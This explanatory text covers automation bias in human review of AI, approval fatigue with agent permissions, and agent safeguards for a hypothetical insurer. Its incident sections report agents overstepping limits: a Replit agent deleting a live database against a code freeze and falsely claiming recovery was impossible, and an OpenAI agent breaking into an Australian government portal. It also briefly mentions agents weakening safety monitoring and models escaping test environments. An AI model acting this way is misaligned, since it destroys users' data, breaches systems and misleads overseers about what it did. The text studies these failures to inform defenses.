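*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a more recent study that Adnan Taib and colleagues published in *Radiology*. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without real AI software. The software had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. Of the cancers the software missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. Eye tracking suggested that they searched less thoroughly when the software had not marked the right spot.

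False alarms did not mislead these readers in the same way. They correctly cleared 39 percent of those cases with AI and 21 percent without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that the effect of false alarms depended on experience. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the falsely flagged scans as normal when they worked alone, but only 23 percent when they saw the AI's false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as normal both times. Both studies were small, with ten and nine readers, and neither involved insurance. Still, a wrongly flagged claim is also a false alarm, which is a reason to have senior assessors review refusals instead of new clerks.

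Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians who were offered advice containing deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those offered error-free advice. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it. People can also struggle to notice when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so a student's sense of being influenced did not indicate whether the AI had helped or misled them.

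The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether reviewers correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI. If the insurer's reviewers can approve a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, the software's design encourages them to approve it.

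A better model may also make reviewers less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Customers can still gain from the better model. If an insurer's model wrongly refuses 2,000 claims and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, 1,000 customers lose out. If a new model makes 200 mistakes and reviewers, who now rarely see one, catch a tenth of them, 180 customers lose out. But an insurer that assumed its reviewers would still catch half would expect only 100 customers to lose out.

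Wrong advice might mislead reviewers even if it came from a respected colleague instead of a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally.

### Approval fatigue

Some software agents ask for permission before each risky step, so their users have to approve requests all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming tool approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the tool presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they pay more attention to an occasional question about something they care about than to a stream of technical commands. They may also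 reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the work.

To measure attention, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these results to argue for its own product, an automated check that replaces most of the requests. The testers also had less to lose than real users, since they weren't working on their own projects. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late results come from different people, who may have differed in other ways. But even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

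The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Organizations tend to describe human review as an extra layer of protection, but it adds little if it mostly catches errors that other checks already catch.

The insurer can't judge its reviewers by how often they overturn refusals alone, either. If they overturn 3 percent of 10,000 refusals, they have corrected at most 300 of the 2,000 wrong ones. The same rate could be excellent if only 300 refusals were wrong. The insurer needs an independent estimate of the error rate, such as one from the audits described earlier, to distinguish these cases.

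### Green and Elish on who benefits from oversight

Weak review can be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Ben Green, a public policy scholar, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence contradicts this. He concludes that the policies legitimize flawed systems. An agency or seller can answer criticism of an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, without fixing the algorithm or explaining why the agency should use it at all.

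Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify its use and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. A private insurer has no equivalent public review, but it could still require the justification and evidence. Its managers could not count human review as a safeguard until they had tested how many wrongful refusals the reviewers catch in 4.2 minutes.

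Green's argument is strongest where agencies approve a bad system only because humans are supposed to review its decisions. But without an oversight rule, agencies might use the same algorithms with no reviewer at all. Where they would, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten helps some people.

Human review also affects who takes the blame when a system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to the failure is blamed for it despite having had little power to prevent it, which protects the system and the organizations behind it.

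One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Cooling water was draining through a valve that had stuck open, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. The press nevertheless blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on their actions drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

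The insurer's reviewers could end up in the same position. If the customer with the burst pipe goes to court, the file will show that a named employee approved the refusal, but not that the employee had four minutes, saw only the false date and had already approved 90 refusals that day. Managers who treat the case as one person's carelessness will retrain or dismiss the reviewer and leave the form as it is.

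### The Swedish mammography trial

People and AI together can still do better than people alone. The best evidence comes from reading mammograms, the same task in which Dratsch and colleagues found strong automation bias. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every image.

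The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Unlike the insurer's plan to review only uncertain cases, this arrangement had at least one radiologist read every examination.

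| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant. The trial also showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse as measured by cancers found between screenings, though that difference was not statistically significant. Sánchez adds that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. None of the trial's analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

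These results are compatible with automation bias. In an invented example with similar totals, 1,000 women have cancer and the software marks 800 of the cancers. Radiologists working alone find 740 cancers, including 120 of the 200 that the software misses. With AI, they find 800, including only 80 of those 200. They therefore find 100 more of the cancers that the software marks but 40 fewer of those it misses. Overall detection can improve even as review gets worse for patients whose cancers the software misses.

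The gain also depends on the software staying accurate. If x is the share of cancers it marks, AI support is better as long as

0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) > 0.74

which is true when x is above 0.68. If a faulty update reduced the share from 80 percent to 60, the radiologists would find 700 cancers with AI, fewer than the 740 they would find alone. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers may overlook a change of this kind once they are used to good performance. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on separate local cases.

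The Swedish trial shows that human review of AI can work, but not that any particular arrangement will. The radiologists were specialists who could judge the image for themselves, whereas the insurer's reviewers would have to check a claim against facts that may not be in the file.

### When joint work succeeds, and whether explanations help

How hard a suggestion is to check may explain much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful combinations of humans and AI. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a full diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that physicians may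 be unable to tell when to accept such advice because checking it takes so much work, but the trial did not test why access helped so little.

It also matters when reviewers see the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without knowing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the image to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than two radiologists alone. The insurer could also hide the model's score until the reviewer has decided, but an independent decision takes the full half hour, so its five reviewers could do this for only 1,400 claims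 a month.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *Human-AI Coevolution* summarizes a simulation in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the AI's advice was deliberately wrong, they followed it in 36.1 percent of cases without an explanation and in about 17 percent when the software highlighted the areas behind its suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, so a convincing one may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

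A summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) could reconcile these findings. It reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Highlighting part of an image shows the radiologist where to look. If the insurer's software explains a refusal with "damage occurred on the first day of cover", it gives the reviewer a persuasive but false reason. The reviewer would know to check the date if the software added that the form had filled it in automatically.

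A warning about individual cases may help more than a general reminder to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on how accurate three other language models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light is only useful if the other models don't make the same mistake. If they all read the same claim record, they would all give a green light to a refusal based on the false date.

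Reviewers also need practice at deciding cases without the machine. Sánchez describes four Polish centers where doctors began using AI to find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found such a growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4 percent in the three months after. Different patients or seasonal effects could explain some of the drop, so this is only an early warning. It would still be sensible for the insurer to have its reviewers decide some claims without the machine every month.

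Feedback is the easiest of these conditions to provide. Reviewers rarely learn that a refusal they approved was wrong, because most customers never appeal. The insurer can take 50 past refusals that senior assessors found to be wrong, mix them into the ordinary queue and intercept the letters before they go out. If the reviewers catch 15, their detection rate is about 30 percent, with a plausible range of 19 to 44 percent. The insurer can then show them the 35 they missed, and repeat the test after giving them more time or access to the phone recordings.

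## AI agents: permissions, chained errors and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent works in a cycle: a language model reads an instruction, plans what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it treats the task as finished. A tool is any program the agent can operate, such as a search function, a database or an email account. A reviewer at the insurer can hold back a refusal letter until someone has checked the claim, but an agent may have changed hundreds of records before anyone reads its answer.

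The model in an AI agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into commands and runs them. An organization can instruct the model to behave in a certain way, or it can set up the software to block certain commands whatever the model writes. Only the second method works when the model misreads a request.

### From a vague instruction to missing customers

Suppose a manager at the insurer gives an agent access to the customer database and tells it to "clean up the duplicate customers before the month-end report".

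| Stage | What the agent does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the instruction | Takes "clean up" to mean "delete" | The manager wanted a list to check |
| Plan | Will match names and addresses and delete the older record in each pair | The plan ignores people who share both |
| Call a tool | Searches the database | Nothing, because the search works correctly |
| Read the result | Treats all 400 matching pairs as duplicates | In 12 pairs, a parent and child with the same name live together |
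| Continue | Deletes 400 records and reports success | Twelve customers vanish from the database |

The harm depended on a vague instruction, a broad permission and a false assumption that guided the agent's next steps. If the manager had asked for a list, the false assumption would only have put 12 wrong entries on it. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete, the database would have rejected the command. If all 400 pairs had been duplicates, the manager might never have noticed that the instruction was vague or the permission too broad.

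Later steps can make the damage worse because they build on the earlier mistake. The next month, the agent might find 12 premium payments that match no customer and refund them, which would make it look as if 12 families had stopped paying. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it.

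### Why the final answer is not enough

In its closing message, the agent would report that it had removed 400 duplicates, and the month-end report would look tidier. A manager who checked only the message and the report would approve the work. The AI judge in Im's tests of airline and retail agents made the same mistake.

Comparing the final database with the correct one would reveal the 12 missing customers, but it would miss other unsafe steps. An agent that opens a confidential medical file while looking for an address changes no records. An agent that gives its own account extra rights can still complete the task correctly, and it keeps those rights afterward. If a developer rewards a model in training only for correct answers, the model gets the same reward for taking a forbidden shortcut as for using a permitted method.

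An organization has to check each action against what the agent is allowed to do, and it has to check before the action runs if the harm could not be undone. This is harder than checking an answer because the same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the context. For example, the command an agent routinely uses to delete a temporary file it created a minute ago could also delete a colleague's file.

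### How errors add up over 50 steps

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability r and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all n steps succeed is r<sup>n</sup>. For 50 steps at 99 percent reliability:

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.605

An agent that gets 99 steps out of 100 right would complete only about 60 percent of such tasks without a mistake.

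| Steps in the task | Flawless tasks at 99 percent per step | Flawless tasks at 99.9 percent per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 percent | 99.0 percent |
| 50 | 60.5 percent | 95.1 percent |
| 200 | 13.4 percent | 81.9 percent |

The steps are probably not independent. The 60 percent figure still holds if 99 percent is the chance that a step succeeds when all earlier steps have succeeded, because every step in a flawless task meets that condition. But a team that counts errors in its logs usually gets an average over all steps, including those that follow a mistake, and the calculation can then be far off.

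For example, an agent might misunderstand one task in ten. Each step of a misunderstood task fails 10 percent of the time, and the agent makes no mistakes in the other nine tasks. The average failure rate is still 1 percent per step, yet about 90 percent of tasks are flawless. Each failed task has about five mistakes, compared with one or two if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly across all tasks. The insurer would see the agent succeed more often than the simple calculation predicts, but do more damage when it fails.

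If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they affect anything else, its effective reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 percent per step, and it completes 95 percent of 50-step tasks correctly. Mistakes are easiest to repair when they produce an error message, as when the agent misspells a command and the database rejects it. The false assumption about parents and children produced no error message, only a confirmation that the database had deleted 400 records.

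Noticing a mistake also doesn't help if nobody can reverse it. Suppose one of the 50 steps is a permanent deletion that goes wrong 1 percent of the time. About ten in every 1,000 tasks will end in a wrong deletion, however well the agent repairs its other mistakes. The insurer may gain more from protecting that one step than from making the other 49 more reliable.

The persistence that lets agents recover from errors can also lead them to bypass restrictions. A useful agent tries another way when a search fails, but the search may have failed because the agent isn't supposed to have the information.

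### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes nine days of work on a front end (the part of an app that users see) for a database of business contacts. The app and database both ran on Replit, and the agent could change the live data.

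Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. It deleted the live database anyway. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) puts the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. No alarm went off, and Lemkin discovered the deletion when he returned to the project.

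The agent then told him that recovery was impossible, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's instructions described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data. Its chief executive apologized, and Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that the company then separated databases and made rollback safer.

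Most of what is publicly known comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and some points remain unclear. Fortune describes the freeze as a protective measure intended to prevent changes to live systems, while other accounts describe it as an instruction to the agent. In either case, it didn't block the command. A technically enforced lock would have blocked it regardless of how the agent interpreted the word "freeze".

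Lemkin also accused the agent of a cover-up. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists fabricated test results and fake data among the reported problems. In the screenshots, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model generates an explanation of its behavior in the same way as any other text. The apology is therefore poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data, and the false statement about recovery may have been a guess rather than an attempt to hide anything. Lemkin could still have lost his data if he had believed that statement and not tried to recover it.

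Unlike the manager in the invented example, Lemkin had given clear instructions. His case is evidence that clear instructions don't make up for broad permissions.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs an online portal with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into that portal while looking for a number. OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation.

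OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI intended the model to use published statistics. The model had access to the live internet but no account for the non-public parts of the portal.

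Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. OpenAI later said the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server.

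| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia set up for tips from the public |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has the weakness |
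| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces it |

After the breach, OpenAI took about 54 days to find out what had happened and another 29 to report it by email. It found the breach only because its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, which prompted a search through billions of earlier runs. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

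Services Australia began fixing the weakness while it was still investigating, and the government started a forensic investigation. None of the accounts mentions deleted data that would need to be restored, but OpenAI's systems had already read the files, and that cannot be undone. OpenAI has since cut these research environments off from the live internet and gives its models saved copies of web pages instead. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also quotes the company's assurance that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff immediately.

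OpenAI changed its description of the damage. In the email of September 10, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* that the company's first public account mentioned aggregate data and file names. The statement four days later also mentioned credentials. Further investigation may explain the difference, but the early assurance of limited damage was still unreliable.

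The seriousness of the breach depends partly on which facts are emphasized. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics and mentioned no sign of a wider compromise. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated". The lack of sophistication isn't very reassuring, since it implies that a government server was easy to enter, even for an agent with an innocent research question.

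OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to give the government a full account. Kwon conceded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The portal's operator could have closed the weakness without knowing every file the agent had read.

### What surveys show about agents acting out of scope

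Two well-documented cases don't show how often such incidents happen, and survey estimates for 2026 range from under a third of organizations to almost two-thirds.

In a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers for Dataiku, which sells AI software, 31 percent overall and 53 percent of those in the UK reported that an agent had gone rogue. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 65 percent of their organizations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope.

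Much of the gap may come from wording. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, describes the UK result as covering agents that affected the business or its customers. In EMA's survey, only 29 percent reported a measurable effect on the organization, close to Dataiku's 31 percent. Another 35.6 percent had caught a near miss before it caused material harm. Together these make about 65 percent, so EMA's headline figure apparently includes near misses. An agent that tried to open a forbidden file and failed could therefore count in EMA's figure but not in the UK one.

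These percentages are also imprecise because the samples are small. EMA had 202 respondents, so even if they were chosen at random, its 65 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If about 100 of Dataiku's respondents were in the UK, the margin for that country's 53 percent is about 10 points. The samples also may not represent companies in general, because people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer questions about them.

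Both sponsors sell products to companies that worry about controlling AI, so they benefit from high figures. But respondents may also report too few incidents. Forty-seven percent of those in EMA's survey had no reliable inventory of their agents, and they couldn't report what an unlisted agent had done.

The share of companies reporting an incident is a poor measure of agent reliability, because it rises with the number of agents each company runs. If each agent independently had a 1 percent chance per year of acting out of scope, a company with 100 agents would have a 63 percent chance of at least one incident a year. To compare agents, the surveys would need counts of the tasks agents completed and the tasks that went wrong, which few companies could provide.

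How much freedom agents have also matters. Vanson Bourne, a research firm, surveyed 3,600 managers at large companies, and 59% said their chatbots and virtual agents could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). UK financial firms, by contrast, have mostly limited agents to supporting human decisions. A low incident rate at a bank that restricts an agent in this way wouldn't predict what happens when another company gives the same agent more freedom.

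### What each safeguard prevents, and what it costs

The Replit and Medicare agents caused different kinds of harm, so the same safeguards would have helped in one case but not the other.

| Safeguard | Replit database | Medicare portal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An account without the right to delete live data would have prevented the loss | Access to saved web pages only would have kept the agent off the portal | Tasks fail when they need something unexpected |
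| Separate test environment | The agent would have deleted a copy | A closed network would have contained the agent | Copies go out of date |
| Spending and rate limits | Little help if one command deletes everything | Might have slowed the agent down | Large legitimate jobs take longer |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Would have worked if software had enforced it | Impractical across billions of test runs | Work waits for a person |
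| Action logs | Show what ran, whatever the agent reports | Allowed OpenAI to find the breach, but late | Storage, privacy risks and reading time |
| Tested backups | Can bring the data back | Can't undo the copying of data | Storage and regular practice |

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if the instruction is vague and the agent's assumptions are wrong. In EMA's survey, 94 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 32.7 percent assigned access on that principle.

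The gap exists partly because somebody has to work out in advance what a task requires. People often give agents to colleagues because nobody has planned the work in detail. If the insurer's agent keeps stopping for lack of access, an impatient administrator may grant it broad rights and never withdraw them. It is better to grant each right for one task and cancel it afterward. This also removes access left over from abandoned trials. EMA found that 30 percent of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or ended, and that many still had working credentials.

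Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read medical letters and send email can leak a letter, which neither permission alone would allow. Whoever approves access therefore has to review an agent's permissions together.

A separate test environment lets an agent make mistakes on a copy of the data. The insurer could let its agent delete "duplicates" there, then have a clerk check a sample before anyone repeats the deletions on live data. Checking about 100 of the 400 pairs would give the clerk a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12 mistakes. But a copy of the customer database contains private information, and replacing it with invented customers may remove the families with shared names that the test needs to include. The separation can also fail. TechTarget lists several AI models that got out of test environments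 in 2026, in some cases because someone had left an internet connection open by mistake, so an organization has to test the barrier as well as the agent.

Rate limits restrict how much an agent can do in a given time. They cap the damage at the permitted rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop the agent. In EMA's survey, 32.2 percent of respondents could detect and contain an unwanted action within minutes, while 54.5 percent needed hours. If the insurer allows 20 deletions an hour and takes three hours to react, it loses at most 60 records instead of 400. But a legitimate cleanup of 400 records would then take 20 hours. The limit has to count records rather than commands, because a single command can empty a database.

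Spending limits likewise stop an agent that keeps calling a paid service. They can also cause harm by stopping a job halfway, for instance after the agent has deleted the old records but before it has created the new ones.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions, rather than for every step, keeps a person in charge of the steps that matter most and makes approval fatigue less likely. If 1,000 tasks have 50 steps each and only one step per task is irreversible, staff get 1,000 requests instead of 50,000. Each request also has to show the consequences of the action. A clerk can't easily judge a line of database code, but might question a request to "delete 400 customer records, 310 of them with active policies".

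The software, not the agent, must enforce the pause for approval. Lemkin had asked to see every change first, but the agent went ahead without showing him. In Smalley and Greig's article, Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, likewise argues that an organization shouldn't make an agent responsible for containing itself. Managers still feel the delay that approval causes. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87 percent of respondents wanted faster authorization for AI projects, and 91 percent of that group also wanted more effective controls.

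Some of that conflict disappears if the insurer makes actions reversible. The database can hide a record for 30 days before deleting it, and the mailing system can hold a letter for an hour before sending it. The agent can then work without asking, and staff can reverse its mistakes if somebody notices them in time. This doesn't suit every action, because a customer may have a legal right to real deletion, and a bank transfer may have to arrive the same day.

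Action logs let an organization establish what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account, though they prevent nothing by themselves. Just over 46 percent of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. OpenAI had records, but they were too large for anyone to read. Information Age reports that the company is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and that it has notified over 100 organizations. An automatic alert in June would have cost much less. The logs and alerts also need to be protected from the agent, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

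Backups also have to be out of an agent's reach, because if one account can delete both the data and the backup, a single mistaken step can remove both. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, a report shared by NewMaxx (2026) in March 2026, describes a coding agent that erased 2.5 years of records and the backups meant to protect them.

Testing a backup means restoring it before an emergency. Lemkin might not have believed the agent's claim about recovery if he had practiced a rollback. A practice run also shows how much work a restoration erases. If the insurer backs up its database every night and the agent deletes the 400 records at four in the afternoon, restoring last night's copy brings back the 12 missing customers but erases every claim that arrived that day. Recovering only the deleted records would be better, but the insurer can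 do that only if it logged which records the agent deleted.

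## Responsibility, incentives and the authority to stop a system

Logs, backups and rollbacks only help if somebody decides to use them. That decision is hard to reach when the person who notices a fault, the person in charge of the system, the person it harms and the person who can switch it off are all different. With the false date of damage, people at the insurer might be in these positions:

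| Person | What they know | What they can do | What the fault costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center clerk | Many callers don't know when the damage happened | Add a note to the file | Nothing |
| Customer | Her own refusal is wrong | Appeal | The money for the repair |
| Data team | The model gives great weight to damage on the first day of cover | Retrain the model | Unplanned work |
| Head of claims, who owns the system | Refusals and costs are on target | Ask for a pause | A missed target |
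| Operations manager | The software is running normally | Switch it off | Blame for the interruption |

The clerk has the most useful information but doesn't know that a model reads the date, and the operations manager, who could stop the refusals within minutes, has no reason to do so. The fault can therefore continue even when everyone does their own job well.

Warnings also lose detail as they move up the organization. The clerk tells a supervisor that callers can't give a date and that the form won't accept a blank. The supervisor writes "some problems with the claim form" in the weekly summary, and the head of claims takes this as a request for a more convenient form.

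Suppose a warning needs four handoffs to get from the clerk to the operations manager, and each has a 70 percent chance of passing it on intact. The warning then has a 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24 percent, chance of arriving. If ten clerks sent warnings by ten separate routes, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one arrived. But if every route runs through the same head of claims, who considers the matter once and has a 30 percent chance of dismissing it, more warnings can't raise the chance above 70 percent.

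A named owner reduces handoffs, provided staff know who the owner is and the owner can pause the system without asking anyone. But the owner is often the manager who would risk missing targets if the system were paused. The insurer could therefore let several people pause the system, including the senior assessors who audit refusals, and require the owner to give written reasons for restarting it. It would have to accept some unnecessary pauses.

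### Why launches are rewarded and prevention is not

A launch has a date and a team that gets the credit. If a team delays a launch by a month to fix a fault, its managers see the delay but not the wrongful refusals the fix prevented. To them, the delay looks much the same as a month spent looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

Monitoring has a similar problem, because one team pays for it and others benefit. Auditing 290 refusals a month takes the insurer about 145 hours, or $7,250 at $50 an hour. If the average valid claim is worth $3,000, the 2,000 claims that the system wrongly refuses each month save the insurer $6 million, of which it later pays out $300,000 after 100 successful appeals. The head of claims would therefore be spending $7,250 on an audit that could show the department's costs should be $5.7 million higher each month.

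Wrongful refusals can persist even when nobody wants them, because managers look into bad results more readily than good ones, and these refusals improve the results. Lost customers, lawsuits and fines may cost more than the refusals saved, but those costs come later and often out of another department's budget.

The insurer could correct the accounts by charging the claims department $3,000 for every wrongful refusal estimated from the audits, which would cancel the apparent saving. The department would then benefit from audits that find few errors, so another department would have to run them.

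Delay can also do harm that nobody sees. Hospitals that kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after a better one came out may have missed cases of sepsis, and no record shows which ones. A company that rewarded staff only for stopping launches would cause harmful delays more often.

### What responsible-AI staff report

Interview studies suggest that these incentives shape daily work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations about their efforts to make AI systems fairer and more accountable. They described unclear accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and incentives that didn't match the goal. Their organizations mostly acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Such an organization will fix the faults that attract attention, which are not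 necessarily the most harmful.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. They also had trouble expressing ethical problems in the metrics their companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising concerns was therefore personally risky, especially for workers from marginalized groups. At the insurer, a reorganization could move the one analyst who understood the clerk's warning to car insurance.

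Both studies are several years old, and conditions have partly changed. Deng and colleagues' review showed that some companies now give staff targets for good documentation. These targets make prevention more visible, but a team can meet them by describing a fault carefully without fixing it. In interviews from 2025, Boufaied and colleagues still found teams putting deadlines and performance ahead of fairness.

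This evidence comes mainly from people describing their own work. Staff whose job is to raise concerns may remember the warnings that managers ignored better than the ones that proved mistaken, and the studies can't show how many delayed launches would have gone well. But other evidence supports these accounts. Participants in NIST's workshops named cost and competitive pressure as barriers to monitoring, and OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers were uneasy about it.

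### What financial regulators found

Regulators can examine a company's documents and question its directors, so their findings depend less on volunteers. APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large institutions in late 2025 and wrote to the whole industry about the results in April 2026. All the institutions it examined were adopting AI, in some cases to sort claims and process loan applications.

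Their boards were keen on the benefits, but many directors still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about the risks. Boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behavior. Such presentations are likely to cover average accuracy and cost savings. The insurer's directors could learn more by asking how many refusals the auditors had overturned and who could stop the system on a Saturday.

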